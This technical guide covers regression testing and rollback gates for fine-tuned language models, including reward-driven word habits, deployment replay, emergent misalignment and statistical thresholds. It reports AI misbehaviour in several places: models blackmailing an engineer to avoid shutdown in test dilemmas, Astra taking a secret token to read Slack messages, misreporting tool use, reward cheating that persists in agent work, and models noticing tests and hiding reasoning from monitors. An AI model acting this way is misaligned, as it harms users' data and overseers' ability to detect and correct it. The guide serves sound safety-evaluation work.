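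With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

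$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

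Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread from that personality to the model as a whole. As mentions increased in samples with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

The habit of mentioning creatures then got into the training data. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and some of these outputs mentioned creatures. A model trained on them uses such words more readily, and its own outputs can become examples for the next round of training. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

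OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

### Checks that would have caught the goblins earlier

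The simplest check is to give the candidate and the reference model the same prompts, count every word in their answers, and list the words whose frequency rose most. The developer doesn't have to guess in advance what might go wrong, but detecting a change in a rare word requires many answers. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and a round of fine-tuning raises this by 175%, to 2.75 in 10,000. A developer who already suspects the word needs about 70,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold. A developer who scans 50,000 words needs a p-value of one in a million to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, which raises the requirement to about 370,000 answers. A large company can generate that many, and the count can run on answers generated for other tests.

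Counting by user group needs far fewer answers. If "goblin" appears once in 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 times as often under the Nerdy instructions, 4,000 Nerdy answers would contain about 31 mentions, and 4,000 ordinary answers about 0.4. A difference this large would stand out even if the developer checked 50,000 different words. Some differences between personalities are intended, so the developer should also compare the candidate's Nerdy answers with the reference model's Nerdy answers. It's uncertain whether counting by group would have revealed the cause in November, because OpenAI found the concentration of mentions under the Nerdy instructions only with GPT-5.4.

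The reward could have been checked even earlier, during training. For each common word or phrase $w$, the developer compares the average reward of outputs with and without it, within the same task:

$$\text{uplift}(w) = \overline{R}_{\text{with } w} - \overline{R}_{\text{without } w}$$

The model will probably learn to overuse a word that has a positive uplift across many unrelated tasks. OpenAI ran this comparison on a word it already suspected, but the same calculation could rank all words. Someone still has to read examples, because a word may score well for good reasons (a correct physics answer often contains "energy").

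A third check is to sample the model during training without the instructions that set its personality. A reward meant for one personality should hardly change the others, so if a habit becomes more common both with and without the instructions, that is a warning that it has spread.

Finally, developers can run the word count on the training data before a round begins, comparing any model-written examples with human text or with data from an early round. For GPT-5.5, this was the last chance to break the loop. Any earlier data used for comparison has to come from several rounds back, because data from the latest round may already contain the habit.

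All of these methods would miss a habit that isn't tied to particular words, such as agreeing too readily. To detect such habits, developers need to evaluate whole answers.

### Replaying real tasks

A developer with an earlier model in use has a large collection of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses them. Software picks past conversations at random, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the candidate model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds to forecast how common they will be after release. Once the model is released, the same graders score real conversations to check the forecast.

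The audit is the part that can find a problem nobody has identified yet. GPT-5.1 habitually used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught this behaviour before release, though they ran it after release and tested it on only this one case.

Replay is harder when the model works with tools. A candidate model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, a judge model is shown the real continuation and the simulated one and picks which is real. The judge wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator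 had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large in Astra's favour would occur by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons. Lesser flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but Astra searched for credentials more often. In one severity-3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret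 token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Running both models through the same simulation was a good choice, because flaws in the simulator affect both. However, the judge mistook Astra's simulated turns for the real ones 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but recognisable. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model did so gave a similar result, with 57% fewer severity-3 flags instead of 53%, but this can't account for suspicions that a model did not write down. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Part of the drop in flags may therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

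Forecasts from replay are useful but rough. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 put the calculator habit at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, when the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues could not show that replay was more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Replay was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones that matter for detecting regressions.

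Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer can measure the effect of these differences by replaying the current model on its own past conversations, where the simulated and real rates should match. The null comparison serves the same purpose in Kaplan's test.

Replay cannot reliably find very rare failures. Neither model received a severity-4 flag in 54,218 tasks, but this rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. A failure that happens once in 200,000 tasks had a 24% chance of appearing at all.

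Developers without conversations of their own can use public ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024, and a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### Why narrow training needs broad behaviour tests

Experiments since 2023 have shown that fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new training data, so testing only related behaviour is unsafe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Requests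 about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so a test with only a few kinds of harmful request could have missed much of the damage. Mixing in 500 examples of safe behaviour lowered the GPT-3.5 figure to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%.

Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful data did. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice cut the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. The drift table above doesn't show these losses because its reference model had itself been trained on the correct advice. Comparing against that model isolates the effect of the harmful answers, but to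 measure a round's full effect, a developer also has to compare the candidate with the model from before the round.

Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that it disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal, which would explain why safety is easy to lose but possible to recover. Other papers attribute the damage to a few unusual training examples, aggressive training settings or the geometry of the loss landscape.

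Besides weakening refusals, narrow training can cause broader misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned on unrelated questions, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaplan recounts that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and rewards that a model had learned to obtain by cheating.

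The original test had only eight questions, which is too few to measure a small change. In one later study of nine open models, 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, but thousands of answers to the same eight questions are not independent.

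The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Before the harmful training, they measured the cosine distance between the model's internal activations for each test prompt and its average activations for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers afterwards. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the models before training. Changing the format of the same content from advice to code, or the reverse, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions.

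A developer can calculate these distances before a round begins and add test prompts close to the new data, since eight fixed questions may all lie far from it. Distant prompts still belong in the test, because the correlation is less precise than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts, and they report the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest.

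### When developers train on the test

When a model fails a behaviour test, the obvious repair is to train it on similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of doing this. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take such actions. This lowered its misbehaviour rate on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

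Training on these dilemmas almost solved the problem as measured by the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

Training on data that looked quite unlike the test gave better results. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those dilemmas.

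The same can happen without deliberate training on a test. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on its rewards. Further safety training with chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

A developer who repairs a failure by training on examples that resemble a test should no longer treat that test as evidence that the candidate is safe. The evidence has to come from a test that differs in both format and topic. If the repair used conversations, for example, the new test could use tasks with tools. The developer also has to keep the new test's situations out of the training data in every later round.

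## Setting the threshold that triggers a rollback

A gate can raise a false alarm and discard a good round, or miss a regression and keep a damaged model. Larger tests reduce both errors, but once the tests are fixed, a stricter threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The developer therefore has to decide how bad each error is.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that discarding a good round wastes 20,000 dollars in training and delay, and that keeping a damaged model costs 180,000 dollars in repairs and lost customers. If $p$ is the probability that the candidate is damaged, discarding it is the cheaper choice when

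$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{20{,}000}{200{,}000} = 10\%$$

A candidate with a 15% chance of being damaged is probably fine, but the developer should still discard it.

To convert this into a limit on a test score, the developer must also guess how often rounds do damage and how much. Suppose one round in five lowers a score by 3 points, the others leave it unchanged, and the standard error of the paired difference is 0.8 points, as in the earlier example with 40 negative and 25 positive flips.

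| Discard the candidate if the measured drop exceeds | Good rounds discarded | Damaged models kept | Expected cost per round (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| 1.0 points | 10.6% | 0.6% | 1,900 |
| 1.3 points | 5.2% | 1.7% | 1,400 |
| 2.0 points | 0.6% | 10.6% | 3,900 |

With $d$ for the size of the damage, $\sigma$ for the standard error and $q$ for the share of damaged rounds, the cheapest threshold is

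$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\ln\frac{(1-q)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}}{q\,C_{\text{miss}}} \approx 1.3$$

If the loss from a miss were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.8 points, and the gate would discard about 15% of good rounds. All the inputs are guesses, and real damage varies in size, so the second decimal place is meaningless. The calculation is still useful for identifying bad rules. Here, rejecting every round whose score drops leads to more than five times the loss of the best threshold.

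### Why "no significant drop" is a poor gate

If a rule rejects a candidate only when its loss is significantly larger than the developer can tolerate, a less precise test is easier to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a candidate has lost 20 points, the developer tolerates a loss of 5, and the test is so small that its standard error is 10 points. The rule rejects the candidate only if the measured loss exceeds 21.4 points, so the candidate passes 56% of the time.

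They also simulated a model tested on 32 separate groups of 512 examples, which could represent languages or types of customer. The candidate improved in 31 groups but lost 2.2 points in the other, exceeding the limit of 2. The rule accepted it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that checked only whether each measured loss was within the limit accepted it in 41%. Accepting this candidate would have done little harm, because its loss was only 0.2 points over the limit. The 20-point example is more worrying because the same rule accepts a seriously damaged candidate.

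### Ruling out a loss larger than the margin

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. It starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the candidate passes only if the data rule this out. With the usual 5% error level, the condition is

$$\text{measured drop} + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \text{margin}$$

The left side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss. For a drop of 1.5 points with a paired standard error of 0.8, the bound is 2.8 points, so the candidate would pass if the margin were 3 points but not if it were 2. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a test of this kind accepted the damaged candidate in 2.6% of trials.

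The candidate with the 1.5-point drop is probably a little worse than its reference model, since the drop is statistically significant, but it passes the 3-point gate because it is very unlikely to be 3 points worse. If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the standard error has to account for the grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for grouped data that counts each model's results by group.

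If flips are as common as in the example, this protection requires about 1,000 questions to give an undamaged candidate an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 4,000 with a 1-point margin. Zhang and colleagues had too few test examples when they trained small networks to read handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 examples per digit and a 3-point margin, every candidate failed, including candidates in a second experiment that were slightly more accurate on average than the old model. Their test used a very cautious bound, which adds about 41 points to the measured loss with 36 examples and a 5% error level, so networks that were already about 95% accurate could not have passed.

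A margin is also hard to justify. Few developers could explain why a loss of 2.9 points is acceptable but a loss of 3.1 is not. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that analysts should report the upper bound itself and let the decision-maker work out what such a loss would cost. If each lost point costs $10,000, a bound of 2.8 points means, with 95% confidence, a cost of at most $28,000. Critics object that if the margin is taken from the data, the data will always pass.

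A developer can use both methods. The upper bound belongs in the report on every round because it is more informative than "passed". But an automatic gate needs a margin that the developer has written down before seeing the results. Trying several confidence levels and reporting the most convenient bound would invalidate the 95% guarantee, unless the developer uses the version that Koobs and Koning construct to allow this.

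### Twenty tests at once

Most retention suites contain many tests. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an undamaged candidate, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

A gate that rejects a candidate for any significant drop would therefore discard almost two thirds of harmless rounds.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 20, so each drop has to be significant at 0.25%. This brings the total risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but a drop that a single test would have detected 80% of the time now has a 37% chance of detection. Getting back to 80% takes 2.2 times as many questions.

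Chandrahas includes two less strict corrections in the evalci library. Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It controls the same risk as Bonferroni's method and never flags fewer tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is considerably less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the tests it flags. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are large, Bonferroni's and Holm's methods flag only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore a good way to choose which tests to investigate.

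All of these corrections apply to tests that look for harm. If a gate accepts any candidate not shown to be harmful, the corrections make it more likely to accept a damaged one, because each test then requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, this kind of gate accepted the damaged candidate 92.7% of the time with one group and 99.7% of the time with 32 groups, partly because of the correction.

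A non-inferiority gate that requires a pass on every test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A candidate that has lost too much on one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate, however many other tests there are. However, adding tests makes the gate more likely to reject good candidates. If an undamaged candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is about 1%. Raising that to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many questions per test. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the true figures are less extreme, but this kind of gate still works badly with a long list of small tests.

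### A reference model that moves

If each candidate only has to score within one point of the previous round's model, losses of 0.8 points per round can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier ten-round example. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference model reveals the decline in the second round.

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software scored on two measures, with a margin of 5 points on each. Every new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each version looked like a reasonable trade compared with the one before, but a policy that compared each version only with the last approved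 one ended up with software that was clearly worse on both measures.

A gate that compares candidates only with the original model can miss the loss of later gains. If a model improves from 80 to 84 over several rounds and a later candidate falls back to 80, the gate will accept it. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that got better and worse in turn, this policy gave the worst results. The policies that controlled bio-creep required each version to be acceptable against every version approved before it. For a single score, this means comparing the candidate with the best model accepted so far.

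Later papers also set limits for a whole series of updates. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cumulative allowance, such as 2 points in total across all future rounds, as an alternative to a fixed reference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to spread a single 5% risk of a wrong verdict over an unlimited number of updates, by giving update number $k$ a share proportional to $1/k^2$. The first update then gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. This limits wrong verdicts, but losses can still add up if each model is compared with its predecessor, because ten updates can each correctly pass with a loss just under the margin.

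If a developer gives up part of a skill on purpose, they should lower the floor for that skill alone and record the reason, because replacing the reference model would lower every floor at once.

### The best of ten checkpoints looks too good

Developers often save several snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during a round and keep the one with the highest score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the highest score will on average be 1.54 points too high. With 100 checkpoints, the excess grows to 2.5 points.

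If the developer uses the chosen checkpoint's original score as the reference and allows a loss of 1 point, the rollback threshold is about half a point above the checkpoint's true score. About two thirds of equally good successors would then fail. Testing the checkpoint again on fresh questions and using only the new score reduces the failure rate to about a quarter. Most of the remaining failures occur because a 1-point margin is too small for such a noisy test.

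Selecting from many candidates can also let a bad one pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that had each lost slightly more performance than allowed and tested every one at the 5% level. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing it once also kept the error rate within the 5% limit.

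Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the same effect on real data, using conventional classifiers instead of language models. The usual rule accepts any update that scores higher on the validation data. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates it accepted were false improvements, meaning they were no better on data held out from the start. Across five collections of tasks, between 38% and 64% of accepted gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above 2 points.

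Sunaryono's gate divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a lower bound on the combined gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the rate of false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%. Random samples of the same size from the updates the usual rule accepted contained more false improvements, so accepting fewer updates does not alone explain the drop.

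### Watching many rounds

A series of small losses can be convincing even if no single loss is. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds them up:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the loss of round $t$ against the fixed reference model, in standard errors, and $k$ is an allowance for noise, typically 0.5. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit, often 4 or 5. Suppose six rounds have losses of 0.9, 1.4, 0.7, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors. None is significant alone, but $S_t$ takes the values 0.4, 1.3, 1.5, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.2, passing a limit of 4 in the sixth round.

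With these settings, an undamaged series raises a false alarm about once in 340 rounds on average, and a lasting loss of one standard error triggers the alarm after about 8 rounds. A limit applied to each round separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 rounds to detect that loss. These figures assume that the errors are independent from round to round. If every round reuses the same questions and the same saved answers from the reference model, one unlucky set of questions counts against every candidate, so the developer should draw new questions from a larger pool each round.

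A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm eventually if it runs for long enough. An e-process can put a limit on the chance that this ever happens. It works like a series of fair bets. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses one to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt, and the same bets can detect regressions if they favour negative flips. Wealth $E$ starts at 1, and each flip changes it:

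$$E \leftarrow E \times \begin{cases} 1+\lambda & \text{for a negative flip} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{for a positive flip} \end{cases}$$

The stake $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If the candidate is no worse than the reference model, the bets do not favour the gambler, so wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. A developer who raises the alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even when checking after every question and free to stop at any time. With a stake of 0.5, eight negative flips in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

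This freedom reduces power. In the example with 40 negative and 25 positive flips, a stake of 0.2 leaves a final wealth of 5.6, and even the best fixed stake would leave only 5.7, although the exact test found the same flips significant. Zampieri (2026), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, found a similar loss of power in simulated clinical trials. Where an ordinary test at the planned size had 80% power, the e-process had about 48%. When the e-process detected an effect, it typically did so about halfway through the trial.

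ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models repeatedly edited their own prompts and checked the results on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, models that kept every higher-scoring edit adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits did not help on fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. With the e-process, the models adopted fewer than one edit per run. The 5% limit applies to each candidate edit separately, so runs that test 100 useless edits could still adopt up to five on average, and a single run could adopt more.

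A developer can also carry the wealth over from one round to the next if each round uses fresh questions. But a long run of good rounds can shrink the wealth to, say, 0.01, and a later regression would then have to multiply it by 2,000 to trigger the alarm. A CUSUM chart never falls below zero, so it reacts faster to damage that starts late and is better suited to a long series. The e-process is more useful for deciding on one candidate when each answer is expensive to check.

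Balachandran combines continuous checking of this kind with a shortcut for updates that change little. If the old and new classifiers disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, the new one cannot be more than 1 percentage point less accurate, so nobody has to check its answers. In replayed streams of requests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When checking was necessary, restricting it to the disagreements reduced the median number of labels from 2,906 to 327. The method works for multiple-choice answers or categories, where "the same answer" is clearly defined, but not for free text.

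### How a suite wears out

A test suite becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a candidate's true loss equals the margin, so it has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions on the same suite, none of them any better, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The chance is lower if the versions resemble one another, and higher if the developer used the failed questions to guide the changes.

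ZayxShawn points out that a larger suite only postpones the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing while the suite stays the same size. Zhang and colleagues treat every repair after a failure as a new attempt, which needs either new data or a repeated-testing plan made in advance.

This requires two suites. Developers use the working suite for daily decisions and may study its failures as closely as they like. They run the held-back suite once on each candidate that has already passed everything else, and learn only whether it passed. They also count how often they use the held-back suite. If they plan ten uses before replacing the questions, they can test at 0.5% each time and keep the total risk at about 5%. This stricter test raises the upper bound for the 1.5-point drop from 2.8 to 3.6 points, so the candidate no longer passes with a 3-point margin.

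### A limit of two lost answers

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate with a much simpler rule. The system, from Fastino Labs, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fine-tune small models automatically. When it repairs a model already in use, the candidate must by default score at least 96% on the requests that the old model got wrong. The candidate may lose at most two correct answers on a sample of requests that the old model got right, and the same limit applies to the test set from the previous checkpoint.

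In one trial, a small model sorted requests from the CLINC150 dataset into 30 categories and got 453 of 2,999 wrong. The first repaired version answered 450 of those 453 correctly (99.3%) and got one of 198 previously correct answers wrong, so it passed. The agent then added 17 training examples aimed at two of the remaining errors. The score fell to 98.5%, and the agent returned to the first version.

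The agent rolled back because of a rule to do so after any drop in the score, not because of the limit of two lost answers. On 453 requests, the drop amounts to about four answers. Even if the second version had four negative flips and no positive ones, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so the drop may well have been chance. Rolling back was still sensible because a false alarm would have done little harm. The first version was ready to use, and the second could have fixed at most two errors.

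Atreja and colleagues chose a count over a percentage because even one systematic pattern of errors deserves investigation in a product, and a percentage would allow more lost answers on a larger test. But a larger test also produces more lost answers by chance. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model with the same command, 163 of 25,282 answers (0.64%) went from right to wrong. At that rate, an unchanged model would lose 1.3 answers on average in a 198-question test and stay within the limit about 86% of the time. In a 2,000-question test, it would lose about 13 and almost never pass.

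*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for changes to the software around a credit-checking agent. A change must significantly reduce the errors it targets and may lose at most 0.5% of previously correct cases. The paper allows a percentage because noise makes a limit of zero impossible to meet. But a fixed percentage can also be too strict, and the unchanged Llama model would probably have failed this limit.

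Running the reference model twice and counting the flips gives a better limit. If chance produces 13 negative flips on average in 2,000 questions, a limit of 21 would reject an unchanged model only about 1% of the time. When the count is below the limit, a reviewer can still read every lost answer and look for a pattern, which preserves what Atreja and colleagues wanted from the count.

### A sample gate

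A gate can also defer the decision to a human reviewer. Suppose a careful review costs $2,000 and always correctly determines whether there is damage. With the costs from the start of this section, accepting is cheapest if the chance of damage is below about 1%, rejecting is cheapest above 90%, and review is cheapest in between. In the example with a possible 3-point loss, the gate would accept drops below 0.8 points, reject drops above 2.3 points, and send the rest to review. Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range where review is cheapest but rarely eliminates it.

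The gate below follows this pattern. It assumes eight retention tests of 2,500 questions each, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points if flips are as common as before. "Loss" means the 95% upper bound on the loss against the best model accepted so far, measured again on fresh questions.

| Measurement | Warning, sent to human review | Hard limit, candidate rejected | Basis of the numbers |
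|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that the round trains | Lower bound on the gain below 1 point | Lower bound on the gain below 0 | 1 point is judgment |
| Critical skills and refusals of dangerous requests | Any lost answer that is lost again on a rerun | Loss above 1 point | Judgment |
| Each other retention test | Loss above 2 points | Loss above 3 points | Judgment |
| Negative flips | More than 99% of reruns of the reference model produce | None | Measured; 99% is judgment |
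| KL divergence on fixed prompts | Above the highest of the last ten accepted rounds | None | Measured; ten is judgment |
| Output diversity | Above the limit for that kind of prompt | None | Judgment |
| CUSUM chart for each test | Above 4 | None | Calculated from the false alarm rate the developer accepts |
| Held-back suite, used once at the end | None | Loss above 3 points, tested at 0.5% | 3 points and ten uses are judgment |

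The 95% level is a convention. Once the developer has chosen it and the margins, they can calculate the number of questions required. With the sizes assumed here, about 9% of undamaged candidates would go to review after the eight retention tests, and almost none would be rejected. A candidate whose true score has fallen by 3 points on one of the tests would be rejected at least 95% of the time.

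Suppose a candidate gains 4 points on its target with a standard error of 1. The lower bound on the gain is 2.4 points, so the candidate passes on the target. Its score on a mathematics test drops by 1.4 points, with an upper bound of 2.2 on the drop, which triggers a warning. Its KL divergence is well above that of any of the last ten accepted rounds, which triggers another. The reviewer reads the mathematics answers that went from right to wrong and the prompts with the largest KL. If the mathematics result is still unclear, the reviewer can test the candidate on more questions, but should decide how many before looking at the results or use an e-process. Reviewers may accept a candidate despite warnings if they record the reason. They should not be able to waive a hard limit for a candidate already under test, because the pressure to make exceptions is greatest just before a release.

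Before relying on such a gate, the developer should test it on models whose condition is known. The reference model, submitted as a new candidate, should pass all the limits on losses but correctly fail the requirement to improve. A copy trained on a known amount of bad data, as in Kaplan's experiments, should fail or at least be sent to a reviewer. If this copy passes without a warning, the tests are too small or too narrow, and changing the threshold may not help.

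## What developers do when a check fails

After a candidate fails a gate, the developer can often keep some of the round's gains. The responses that take the least effort need only more testing or existing weights. Retraining takes more, and restoring the old model discards the whole round. If users already have the faulty model, speed matters more than saving the round, because the model keeps doing damage while the developer repairs it.

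### Measuring again

The developer should first rule out a fault in the test, because retraining the model won't fix one. For example, in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

If the setup is sound, the drop may still be chance. Suppose one round in five does damage, and the test detects that damage 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After an alarm, the candidate has an 80% chance of being damaged. If a second test of the same size, on fresh questions, raises no alarm, the chance is still

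$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.032}{0.070} = 46\%$$

so one clean rerun is a poor reason to accept the candidate. If the second test has four times as many questions, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. As with any retest, the developer has to fix its size in advance.

### Repairs that need no training

If the drop is real, an earlier checkpoint from the same round may be free of it. The Qwen model that learned competitive programming from its own attempts solved 81% of problems after 50 steps and almost none after 200, so its developers could have kept a checkpoint from step 50 instead of losing the whole round. Most drops are less severe. Suppose the target skill has gained 5 points by step 200 and 6 by step 400, while the score on a retention test has fallen 0.5 points by step 200 and 3 by step 400. Stopping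 at step 200 keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the loss.

An earlier checkpoint is not always better. In the experiments with invented biographies, recall of old facts collapsed early in training and then partly recovered. The chosen checkpoint also has to pass the gate on questions that weren't used to choose it, because the best of several scores tends to overstate a checkpoint's performance.

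Another option is to average the weights of the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{reference}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{candidate}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the reference model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the candidate. The developer can try a few values in between, and the only added work is testing them. Both models need the same architecture, which they normally have when one was trained from the other. When Thede and colleagues merged old and new weights, they reduced forgetting but also lost part of the improvement, which suggests that averaging offers a compromise rather than a full fix.

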